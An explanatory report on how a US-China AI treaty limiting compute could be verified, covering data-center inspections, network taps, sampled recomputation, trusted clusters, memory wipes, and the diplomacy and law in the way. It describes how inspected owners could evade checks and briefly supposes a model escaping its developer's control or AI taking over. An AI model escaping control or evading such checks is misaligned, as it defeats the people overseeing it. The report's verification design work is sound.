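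A leak would also be harder to trace if ten countries had inspected the site, because each could blame another. American spies used UN inspections in Iraq as cover, so any of these accusations would sound plausible. By contrast, if China alone inspected an American site and a Chinese company soon copied its methods, the United States would have a clear suspect.

A country can learn the result of an inspection without handling the evidence. One inspectorate could do the checking and send the same short report to ten governments. Adding another recipient would create almost no risk of exposing secrets and would avoid the substantial risk of admitting that government's own team and equipment.

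### Why a customer might object

The owner's consent to inspection does not cover its customers, who may have promised secrecy to other people. A hospital that uses a rented model to summarise medical records has a duty of confidentiality to its patients. A bank might accept inspection by Swiss officials but not by officials from a country where its clients have enemies.

In some cases the owner could not open the records, because many recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which hides a customer's code and data even from the company that runs the machine. Customers who pay for this protection would not want an inspection agreement to remove it.

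The inspection scheme could also create a new secret to protect. MIRI's design requires the owner to keep a copy of the data that passed through its network, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as inspectors might ask about it. A customer might expect the owner to delete its requests after a day, but they could stay on the site for a year. The treaty should limit how long the owner must keep this data, although a short limit would give inspectors less time to discover an old violation.

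### Managed access in a server hall

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, addresses a similar problem for chemical companies. A member can request a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, including at plants with trade secrets. Under the convention's managed access rules, inspectors may enter, but the inspected country may limit what they see.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex lets the inspected country remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical tests to whether particular chemicals are present. The country may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random instead of visiting all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated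 to the suspected violation.

Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants. But no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, so the rules for the most hostile cases have rarely been used outside exercises. Researchers at Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre nevertheless recommend the chemical weapons organisation as an institutional model for AI, especially for the way it involves industry (AMC Insights, 2026).

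At the Swiss facility, staff could cover screens, customers' names and any equipment that inspectors did not need to see. Inspectors would still read the chips' serial numbers and check the cables. But if a government customer wanted 70 racks completely covered, inspectors would be unable to see about 5,000 chips. The treaty would need to limit the number of covered racks and require other evidence about them, such as proof that the covered chips were in small groups connected to each other only by slow cables.

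Inspectors should select racks by a random draw that both sides can watch. This also protects the owner, because inspectors who chose freely might pick the racks of a customer that competes with a company in their own country.

Equipment is harder to agree on, since each side may suspect that the other has altered it. The inspectors could bring several identical scanners and let the owner choose one for them to use and another to take apart. Harack and colleagues point out that when both sides need to examine a device, whichever side has it last could alter it after the other has finished. They propose a shared laboratory where both sides examine the device together and then keep it under joint guard.

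Even this would not make a complicated chip trustworthy. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival countries could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Inspectors should therefore use the simplest equipment that can do the job.

A chemical test can detect a banned substance without revealing a company's recipe. Inspectors of AI data centers need a similar test for banned computations, and covering the racks does not give them one.

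### Commit, sample and recompute

Under the main proposal, one country would run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to another country without showing it the data. Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, has described how the United States and China could use such techniques to check compliance with an AI treaty.

The scheme relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a different hash, and working backwards from the hash to the file is impractical. The owner can therefore commit to one version of its records by handing over a hash today. If it hands over the file next year, the inspecting side can confirm that the file is the same.

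Suppose that a bank sends a question to an AI model in the Swiss facility. In MIRI's design, the check would work roughly like this:

1. The question and the model's answer travel through a cable. A glass splitter copies the light in the cable to a monitoring device called a network tap.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the data and sends them to the inspecting side. The owner receives the same hashes and recalculates them, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
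3. The owner keeps the original data on site, with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the inspecting side picks a random sample of the hashes.
5. The owner puts the matching data into an isolated cluster of computers, which recalculate the hashes. If the data are missing or the hashes differ, the owner has failed the test.
6. The cluster runs the job again on the model that the owner declared and compares the new answer with the recorded one.
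7. Software checks whether the job was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
8. The computers in the cluster compare their conclusions. If they agree, the cluster releases a pass or a fail. After a fail, it may also identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

The owner has to commit to all of its records before anyone chooses the sample of jobs that inspectors will examine. An owner who knew the sample in advance could prepare innocent records for those jobs.

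The formula for sampling racks also works for computing jobs. If 1% of jobs break the rules, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding a violation. If only 0.1% do, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. These numbers stay the same however many jobs the data center runs, so the scheme is practical at a large site. But if all jobs are of similar size, violations in 0.1% of jobs at the Swiss facility would use the output of 100 chips, and violations in 1% would use that of 1,000. Where job sizes vary, inspectors should sample by the amount of computing, so that a huge training run is more likely to be checked than a single question from a bank.

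Checking a sample can reveal false records, but not work that was never recorded. MIRI's design therefore adds other checks, such as comparing the declared jobs with the chips' capacity and testing whether the chips' memory holds anything undeclared.

Cankaya does not expect these checks to catch everything. A government that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time, so it should be deterred if

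chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Even a 95% chance of detection might not deter a country if a single secret success could give it a decisive lead.

### Whose computers would do the checking?

Harack and colleagues propose running the checks with confidential computing, a chip feature that hides data and lets outsiders confirm which program the chip is running. The United States and China could both approve the checking program, then let it examine American data without revealing that data to China.

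The proposal's weakest point is that both sides would have to trust the chips. A skilled government might find a flaw in them, and the researchers note that Nvidia did not design the feature on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A Chinese official might also doubt that a US chip company could resist pressure from its own government.

MIRI's design tries to avoid this problem by using at least three small clusters. The owner's side trusts one, the inspecting side trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Their hardware and software come from different suppliers, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. The clusters receive the same data, and nothing leaves until their results match. The two sides only need to jointly inspect simple parts that can't compute, such as the glass splitters.

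Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. Each side could use a powerful chip to do the calculation and a much simpler computer to compare the result with the answer the owner had recorded. The powerful chip would have no access to the recorded answer, so it could not be used to fake a match.

The disadvantage for the American owner is that a Chinese-approved computer would process its secrets in readable form. The cluster would have only a few, tightly controlled outside connections, but according to Cankaya, a leak of even a few bits (yes-or-no units of information) could matter.

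Nuclear researchers have built devices on the same principle. One, called CIVET, analyses radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the result is acceptable. But judging a warhead's radiation is much simpler than judging the purpose of a computing job.

### What a pass or fail could give away

A cluster that released 3,000 one-bit results a day would need more than seven million years to leak a one-terabyte model. But some valuable secrets are small. A corrupted cluster could in principle leak a 256-bit encryption key within a day, so MIRI's design also controls the timing of messages and limits how often a computer may fail to produce a result.

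The choice of questions could put secrets at greater risk than the answers do. If an inspecting government could choose any test, it could ask whether a bank's documents mentioned a certain company, and a single "yes" might be worth a lot of money. Both sides should therefore approve each test in advance.

If the inspecting side disclosed all its tests, a developer could train a model to pass them. Harack and colleagues would let the inspecting side keep some test questions secret, while the owner's side ran its own checks to make sure the hidden material was not being used to steal anything.

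Sometimes software won't be able to decide. Human experts could then read selected records inside the cluster's building and report a single yes or no, perhaps with a flag that both sides could see from outside. The experts would remember what they read, so Harack and colleagues suggest barring them from jobs with governments and major AI companies for some years. In the most extreme case, the experts might have to live apart from society for years, which the researchers consider unworkable in most situations.

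### Exact reruns and false alarms

The same AI job can give slightly different results when repeated. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. If the cluster checks for an exact match, it may wrongly flag an honest owner's results, but if it allows small differences, an owner may be able to hide information in them.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that divides training into blocks and saves the model's state at the start and end of each one. A checker can then rerun one block inside protected hardware without repeating the entire training run. The checker compares hashes to see whether anyone has changed the records, and compares the rerun's numbers with the original ones, accepting small differences within a tolerance.

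Cankaya argues that repeated calculations should match the originals exactly. The owner would record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips handled together. Cankaya has used this method to reproduce the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a language model far smaller than the leading ones, but has not yet made the software efficient.

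Equipment faults would still cause some mismatches. If one check in 10,000 failed for an innocent reason and the cluster ran 3,000 checks a day, the inspecting side would receive about nine false alarms a month. It could not treat each one as a treaty violation, but if it ignored them, a cheater could blame a real mismatch on a faulty chip. The parties would need to measure the normal error rate before the treaty took effect and agree on what further evidence the owner must provide after a failure.

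### What is ready, and what it would cost

Inspectors could already use covers, random selection and jointly examined cameras, but they could not yet run the full computing check. Harack and colleagues estimate that countries could verify rules on data center computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. Add-on devices might take only several months of focused work, while new features inside AI chips would take several years to design and deploy widely. These estimates are expert judgements, because nobody has built a complete system to base them on.

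Network taps are the most mature part. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use similar devices to record traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya puts the initial cost of taps between a data center and the outside world at less than 0.01% of the site's cost. If the Swiss facility cost $5 billion, the taps would initially cost less than $500,000.

The low price is for tapping the cables that carry traffic into and out of the site. Customers' questions and the model's answers pass through these cables, but most of the data exchanged during training stays inside. Tapping the internal network is much harder because it carries far more data. The cheapest taps are therefore best suited to checking inference, although a treaty may mainly concern training.

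The taps also need a device that stops them, or the owner, from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes one and estimates that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. For the entire system, MIRI's working paper sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For $4 billion of hardware, these limits would be $400 million and $40 million. They reflect what governments and companies might accept and are not estimates of what the system would cost.

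Confidential computing is already on sale, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers it better suited to checks on single chips than to a large training run, though Nvidia has advertised versions for large groups of chips. Aarne writes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that the existing tools are a patchwork without common standards, and that governments can hardly agree to require something they have not defined. However, cloud customers want this kind of protection for their own reasons, so companies may pay for some of the development.

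Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for a trusted cluster. With these mathematical proofs, the owner could show that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. But generating the proofs is slow. In one experiment, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, a rate of about 108 proofs a day.

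Harack and colleagues call such proofs impractical at scale. Cankaya is more hopeful because inspectors need only a sample. At that speed, 100 chips could produce almost 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the recorded requests broke the rules. But a model 100 times larger might require ten times as much computation per proof, and researchers have not yet worked out how to reproduce AI chips' exact rounding inside a proof.

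### Prototypes and tests in 2026

The most detailed results concern memory. *Memory Wipes*, a paper by the British hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a way to show that a machine is not holding undeclared data. The owner fills the memory with numbers that the inspectors can predict. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random locations and give the machine too little time to recalculate them or fetch them from elsewhere. If the right answers arrive in time, the numbers must be filling the memory, which leaves almost no room for anything else.

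Amodo Design first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card, and wiped more than 1,900 of its roughly 2,000 megabytes of working memory as well as an attached drive. It then measured how fast the method ran on Nvidia H200 hardware. From these measurements, it estimates that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray, a unit that holds several AI chips, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. In the test, one drive slowed so much that writing one terabyte took about an hour and 35 minutes.

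All connected machines at the Swiss facility would have to be wiped at the same time, since the owner could otherwise move data between them. At the rent assumed earlier, a 43-minute stop would cost the owner about $215,000, compared with $7.2 million for a full day. Inspectors could not ask for a full wipe often unless engineers can speed up the disks or store data separately from the chips.

Two larger projects are under way, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is combining network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips, which would test much of the scheme described above. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. The article gives no results from either project.

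Other researchers are testing pieces of the system. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current in an H200 chip to check the operator's claims about what the chip is doing. Cankaya also describes an AI inspector, built on the Claude model, that reads data such as a chip's power use and temperature and judges whether the chip is training a model or running one. Human inspectors might then not have to read sensitive records, but the owner could try to mislead the AI inspector.

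These tests involve single chips, trays or racks, but the Swiss facility has about 1,400 racks. According to Baker and colleagues, governments still have to build, among other things, small clusters that both sides can physically secure. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey dated December 1, 2026 by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concluded that the tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty that stopped training today would probably have to shut data centers down, and better tools would allow them to reopen.

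### Where would the trusted cluster stand?

The cluster would hold readable copies of some of the data center's most valuable secrets, so the rivals would argue over where to put it, just as they would over where to put the data center itself. The Oxford and MIRI designs put it in different places.

| | Oxford report | MIRI design |
|---|---|---|
| Where would the cluster stand? | Preferably in a neutral country | Inside each inspected data center |
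| Would confidential data leave the inspected site? | Yes, in encrypted form | No |
| What would both sides have to trust? | Confidential computing and joint security | Simple optical parts and joint security, with each side also trusting its own computer |
| What might worry the owner most? | Someone could steal the data at the neutral site | The rival's computer would handle secrets inside the owner's building |
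| What might worry the inspecting side most? | The host or the owner could interfere with the tests | The owner controls the surrounding building |

For a data center in Texas, the United States would have to send encrypted American data to a neutral country or let a Chinese-approved computer into Texas, and it might refuse both. The choice is easier for the Swiss facility because the cluster could stand in a separate building on the same site. The data would never leave Switzerland, and neither rival would control the surrounding territory. Inspecting data centers in a third country has this advantage only for the machines located there.

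Swiss police could guard the outside of the building, while American, Chinese and Swiss staff watched the entrance and one another. Harack and colleagues propose that nothing go in or out unless both rivals agree. Each rival might also keep the right to erase or destroy the cluster's computers if someone attacked the building. An owner could misuse this right to avoid failing a test, but the inspecting side would still have the hashes and could demand the same data again.

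The host could still obstruct the cluster's work, so Harack and colleagues suggest building several clusters in different countries. No host could then demand concessions by threatening to close the only one. But each extra cluster is another place where secrets could leak. This risk is greater in MIRI's design because every inspected data center would need its own cluster, though a cluster might fill only three racks.

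Harack and colleagues say that work on building a neutral cluster could start now, but they know of no public solution to its hardest security problems. Cankaya does not resolve how the two sides would safely install the computers, power them and send them instructions. A Swiss pilot could start with an openly available model and invented customer data, so that a leak during the first tests would do no harm.

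### Publishing secrets instead of protecting them

Plan A's published research and open training logs would make some of these secrets, such as training methods, public, so inspectors could not steal them. Outside experts could also search the published material for dangerous work that a pass-or-fail test had missed.

Making companies' methods public would simplify inspections, but companies would lose much of the advantage they gain from their research, and a dangerous method would reach every government and company that could use it. MIRI's design lets a company keep its methods private, but other countries then have to rely on a few tests and on the people who wrote them.

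The cluster would still be needed even if the logs were public. Readers would have to know that the logs were accurate, and customers' conversations would remain private under Plan A. Chip designs and security layouts would also need protection.

A treaty could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to publish the logs of their largest training runs and using the cluster to check customers' jobs. Network taps could also produce hashes of the training records, so anyone could later check whether a company had changed its published log. The negotiators would then have to decide which training methods were too dangerous to publish, and whether to trust companies to identify them.

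## Would the United States, China and other governments agree?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. As of early December 2026, neither has publicly agreed to limit its AI compute or to let the other's inspectors into a data center, at home or in a country such as Switzerland.

### What the two governments have said

The Trump administration opposes international rules on AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in February, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he was open to working with other countries on some security threats, according to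 Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

The administration would rather spread American technology and let other countries adopt American standards along with it, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In its AI Action Plan, the administration complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and are increasingly influenced by the Chinese Communist Party.

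These objections apply most directly to an international inspectorate. A deal in which American and Chinese officials inspected each other's sites would fit the stated policy better because it would create no central authority. But it would require American companies to admit Chinese officials.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the government wants the UN to play the central role in AI governance and is also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). When a journalist asked in November about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, the ministry's spokesperson replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

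Chinese officials appear to have made no public offer to admit foreign inspectors to data centers. China has accepted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not reject foreign inspectors on principle. But near the end of the talks on the 1996 nuclear test ban, it pressed for a rule that an on-site inspection would need 30 votes in a 51-member council, four more than a simple majority. China wanted inspections to be possible but hard for other countries to start, and it might want the same for AI.

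### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On September 23, 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, the Council's president that month, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain and is therefore a matter for the Council. Kratsios replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

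The other governments were also divided. France's foreign minister called for common rules and stronger safeguards within the UN (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Russia's representative said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that talks between governments should proceed by consensus. Under a consensus rule, any one government could block inspections.

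The most direct support for verification came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He proposed systems that would let states assess the most advanced AI models and verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do, but neither he nor Amodei can commit a government.

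The UN Security Council has the legal power to impose inspections, as it did on Iraq. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so both would have to consent to being inspected.

### Talks are not inspections

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that week. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Donald Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

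Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not describe any way for either country to check this promise. Checking it would be very hard because an inspector would need access to military command systems.

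| Step | Have the United States and China publicly agreed to it? |
|---|---|
| Exchange views on AI risks | Yes, in September 2026 |
| Warn each other of serious incidents | Yes, in September 2026 |
| Keep humans involved in major military decisions | Yes, in November 2026, according to Bessent |
| Exchange methods for testing advanced models | Bessent expected this before the November meeting |
| Limit training or AI compute | No |
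| Declare their data centers to each other | No |
| Admit each other's inspectors, or those of an international body | No |

The incident channel is useful, but it gives neither government a right to inspect the other's data centers. If an American model escaped its developer's control, US officials would decide when to call Beijing and how much to tell it. The public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

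Xi and Trump also kept their earlier positions. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

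Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. The two governments can evidently hold talks on AI safety while the United States tries to limit China's compute, but inspections would need much more trust than talks do.

### Why the leader and the follower both hesitate

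The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, by Epoch AI's count. If they agreed to freeze their compute at today's levels, China would be agreeing to stay at about a seventh of the American total. If they agreed on equal limits instead, the United States would have to shut down about six-sevenths of its compute or let China catch up.

Inspections risk exposing more in the United States, which leads in AI, because its companies have more secrets that a rival would want. China has other reasons to worry, since inspectors might find smuggled chips or discover that its AI industry is weaker than its rivals believe.

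A simple model shows when a deal is still possible. It follows one that the political scientist James Fearon used in 1995 to explain why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Let the total benefit of advanced AI be 1, and suppose that the winner of a race would get all of it. A country thinks it has a chance *p* of winning and that the race has a risk *r* of ending in a catastrophe for everyone. A deal would lower that risk to *d*, but inspections would cost the country *k* in lost secrets. It should accept a share *s* of the benefit only if

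*s* × (1 − *d*) − *k* ≥ *p* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose both countries give the United States an 80% chance of winning a race and China 20%. They put the risk of catastrophe at 10% in a race and 2% under a deal, and expect inspections to cost nothing. For a deal to be worthwhile, the United States then needs at least 73.5% of the benefit and China at least 18.4%. That leaves about 8% to bargain over, so both could gain.

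If each country lost secrets worth 5% of the total through inspections, the United States would need 78.6% and China 23.5%. That adds up to 102%, so no deal could satisfy both. Whether an agreement is possible could therefore depend on how well inspections protect secrets.

Optimism about winning can also prevent a deal. If inspections had no drawbacks but China thought it had a 40% chance of winning, it would demand 36.7% of the benefits, and the two demands would add up to 110%. These numbers are invented, and real governments can't divide the benefits of AI so neatly. But the model explains why a government might refuse a deal even if it took the danger seriously.

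Daley considers a smaller bargain that avoids the fight over shares. Each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to stop training. Each would give up only the ability to surprise the other. Daley concludes that the leading country would still have little reason to join if it expected a short lead in AI to become permanent, because it would then value surprise highly.

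Each government would also prefer to keep its machines at home, where its police protect them and its economy benefits from them. It might agree to put one data center in Switzerland but refuse to move most of its compute abroad, so inspectors would still have to visit sites in Texas and Guizhou.

### Would a deal make China stronger?

Tom Davidson argues that Plan A, the proposal to put American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, would remove much of the American lead. China would nearly catch up in compute. It would also catch up in software, because companies would have to publish their research.

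Forethought gives these shares of the world's compute under the plan. The protected reserves match each country's share before the deal.

| | Share of the protected reserves | Share of compute in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

If the deal collapsed and both countries kept their machines, China would start the new race with 57% as much compute as the United States, up from 10% before the deal. If they destroyed each other's data centers, China would lose that gain but still have the published research and probably chip technology as good as America's. Since China also has more industry, Davidson thinks it could plausibly end up dominant. He fears this would lead to a single global dictator.

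Davidson does not consider this objection decisive, because he thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of AI taking over much more than it would raise the chance of Chinese domination. He would like a version that does more to preserve the present balance, but China's government would have less reason to sign it. China is unlikely to accept inspections in return for a promise to keep a tenth of the American total.

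The United States' share of world compute would fall under the plan, but its total would still be more than 4,000 times larger in 2040 than at the start, because world compute would grow about 10,000-fold. China's total would grow 25,000-fold, however, and relative strength is what matters if the deal fails. The rest of the world would gain the most, with its share rising from 12% to 45%, which could make the plan popular with governments that have little compute today.

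A more modest verified limit could serve both countries while changing their shares less. The United States would learn where China's smuggled chips had gone, and China would learn whether an American company was about to make a sudden leap. If both governments believe that a fast race could end in a loss of control, each also gains from slowing the other down.

The United States could offer China more chips in return, but China may value that offer less than it used to. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own. He also thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States has a strong negotiating position but less reason to hurry.

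### Three inspections or seven

A dispute over the number of inspections helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect an underground explosion there but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Early that year, as Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven.

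In a December 1962 letter to President Kennedy, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections. He believed that an American negotiator had already called such a number acceptable, but the negotiator denied this. The United States had lowered its demand from up to 20 inspections a year to seven, partly because new research showed that fewer Soviet earthquakes resembled explosions than previously thought.

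The difference between three and seven visits had some technical importance. If there were 20 suspicious tremors each year and five were secret tests, inspectors who visited three sites at random would have a 60% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits would raise that to 92%. If there was only one secret test, neither number of visits would reliably find it, since the chances would be 15% and 35%.

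A compromise on five inspections would probably not have saved the ban, because the two sides had not settled how inspections would work. The Soviet government wanted to fix the number before discussing those details. Both leaders could defend a number in public more easily than they could explain how far they trusted the other side. Khrushchev feared spying, and Kennedy needed a number that two-thirds of the Senate would accept.

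Negotiators of an AI agreement could repeat this mistake. If the United States asked for 20 visits a year to Chinese data centers and China offered five, the number would matter little until they agreed on what inspectors could do during a visit. Five visits in which inspectors chose 270 racks at random would be more useful than 20 in which the host decided what they saw.

The comparison with 1963 has limits. Other countries can detect an underground explosion by its tremors, but a training run sends no such signal abroad, so inspections would matter more for AI. Daley also notes that some arms-control agreements depended on both sides accepting rough equality and their own vulnerability. A country that expects to win an AI race permanently may not accept either condition.

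In August 1963, governments settled for a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without entering each other's territory, but still allowed tests underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. An AI agreement that covered only what satellites can see, such as the construction of very large data centers, might likewise lead companies to train models at many smaller sites.

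### Approval and searches in the United States

A US president can sign a treaty, but can ratify it only if two-thirds of the senators voting approve. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed by 74 votes to 26 in 1997. The nuclear test ban treaty failed in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. An AI treaty that let Chinese officials into American companies would need many votes from both parties.

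The president could instead ask for a simple majority in both houses of Congress, or make an agreement alone, which would be quicker but weaker. Barack Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump left it in 2018. A 1961 law also prevents a president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could argue about whether AI chips count as armaments.

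The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects companies as well as people, would then apply to inspections in Texas. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that safety inspectors normally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. The Court exempts a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but data centers probably don't qualify today.

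Congress faced the same problem with chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes account of each country's constitutional limits on searches, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry the convention out. Under that law, inspections work like this:

1. The US government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner agrees, nobody needs a warrant.
2. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It does not need evidence of a crime, but it has to show, among other things, that there was a proper basis for choosing the site.
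3. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant. It must show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a violation.

US warrant rules make an inspection based on suspicion harder to enforce than a random one. For example, China might have intelligence about a Texas data center but refuse to show it to an American judge. An AI treaty should therefore rely mainly on random visits to declared sites, for which administrative warrants would be relatively easy to get.

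The 1998 law also lets companies claim compensation from the US government if inspectors take their trade secrets. AI companies would surely demand the same, although a court would struggle to value a stolen training method. Another provision lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. If Congress copied this provision for AI, China could pass an identical law, and either country could then keep inspectors out of the most important sites.

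A Swiss data center would avoid part of this problem. US courts generally do not require warrants for searches abroad, and Swiss law would govern the inspectors' entry. But US export law can treat letting a foreign citizen see controlled technology as an export to that person's country. So even in Switzerland, the American owner might need a licence, or an exemption from Congress, before a Chinese inspector could look closely inside a rack.

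### Secrecy law in China

China's government can get a treaty approved more easily than the United States government can. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's smaller permanent body, ratifies important agreements and rarely defies the leadership. Companies in China also have much less chance of blocking an inspection in court.

China's secrecy laws are the larger obstacle. They define state secrets broadly, and the government can classify information after a company has created it. A 2023 revision extended the Counter-Espionage Law to documents and data that concern national security or national interests, even if nobody has marked them secret. An engineer who showed a job log to an American inspector could face prosecution under these laws. Companies also need official approval to send some kinds of data abroad.

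China has relaxed similar rules when it had enough to gain. For more than a decade, it refused to let American regulators fully inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed on US stock exchanges, partly because the audit files might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from the exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors spent that autumn in Hong Kong reviewing files from two audit firms. Their agency announced in December that it had complete access.

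That case is encouraging for AI inspections, especially because the inspectors worked in Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, rather than in mainland China. But the United States offered something Chinese companies wanted badly, and the files were about accounts. China may guard its most advanced AI systems more closely, whatever the United States offers.

### Hosts, buyers and states that stay outside

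A treaty between the United States and China could not bind Switzerland, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates without their consent. By Epoch AI's count, about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, though some of it is in data centers that American companies run. That 18% is 12 times the compute of the secret project that Plan A considers.

Many of these governments want a say. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Access to the technology was a common concern. A country that buys all its chips abroad might see a US-Chinese treaty as a way to deny it chips.

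The 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty shows what such governments might ask for. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for a promise of peaceful nuclear technology. Many of them later complained that the nuclear powers had not disarmed as promised. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that required inspections only in the smaller countries would cause the same resentment.

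The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a stronger approach to countries that have not joined. Since 2000, it has forbidden members to trade certain chemicals with them. Belfield has proposed a similar restriction for AI, under which only countries that met an agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

A trade ban would work only while outsiders had no other supplier. Huawei could sell to anyone who disliked inspections unless China joined and made its chip makers observe the ban as well. A host country that joined under pressure might cooperate as little as possible, so it would be better to also offer these countries benefits such as computing time, seats on the governing body or the right to see inspection results from their own territory.

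### Smaller first steps

Governments could try several things that do not require a treaty.

| First step | What would governments have to accept? | What would they learn? | What could go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared guidelines | Common definitions and forms for counting chips and reporting incidents | Whether they mean the same thing by "AI chip", "training run" or "incident" | Governments might present the guidelines as verification |
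| Voluntary visits | Visits by foreign experts to a company that invites them | Which equipment and secrets cause the most trouble | Companies would invite inspectors only to sites with nothing to hide |
| A trial at one site | Repeated inspections of one small data center, perhaps in Switzerland | How often inspectors find a planted violation | Success at a small site might not carry over to a site with 100,000 chips |

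Governments are most likely to agree on shared guidelines. At the Security Council, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed a common definition of AI incidents, which US and Chinese officials will need anyway for their new channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent wants to exchange methods of testing models. Officials could add a standard form for declaring a data center, which would not require them to admit inspectors.

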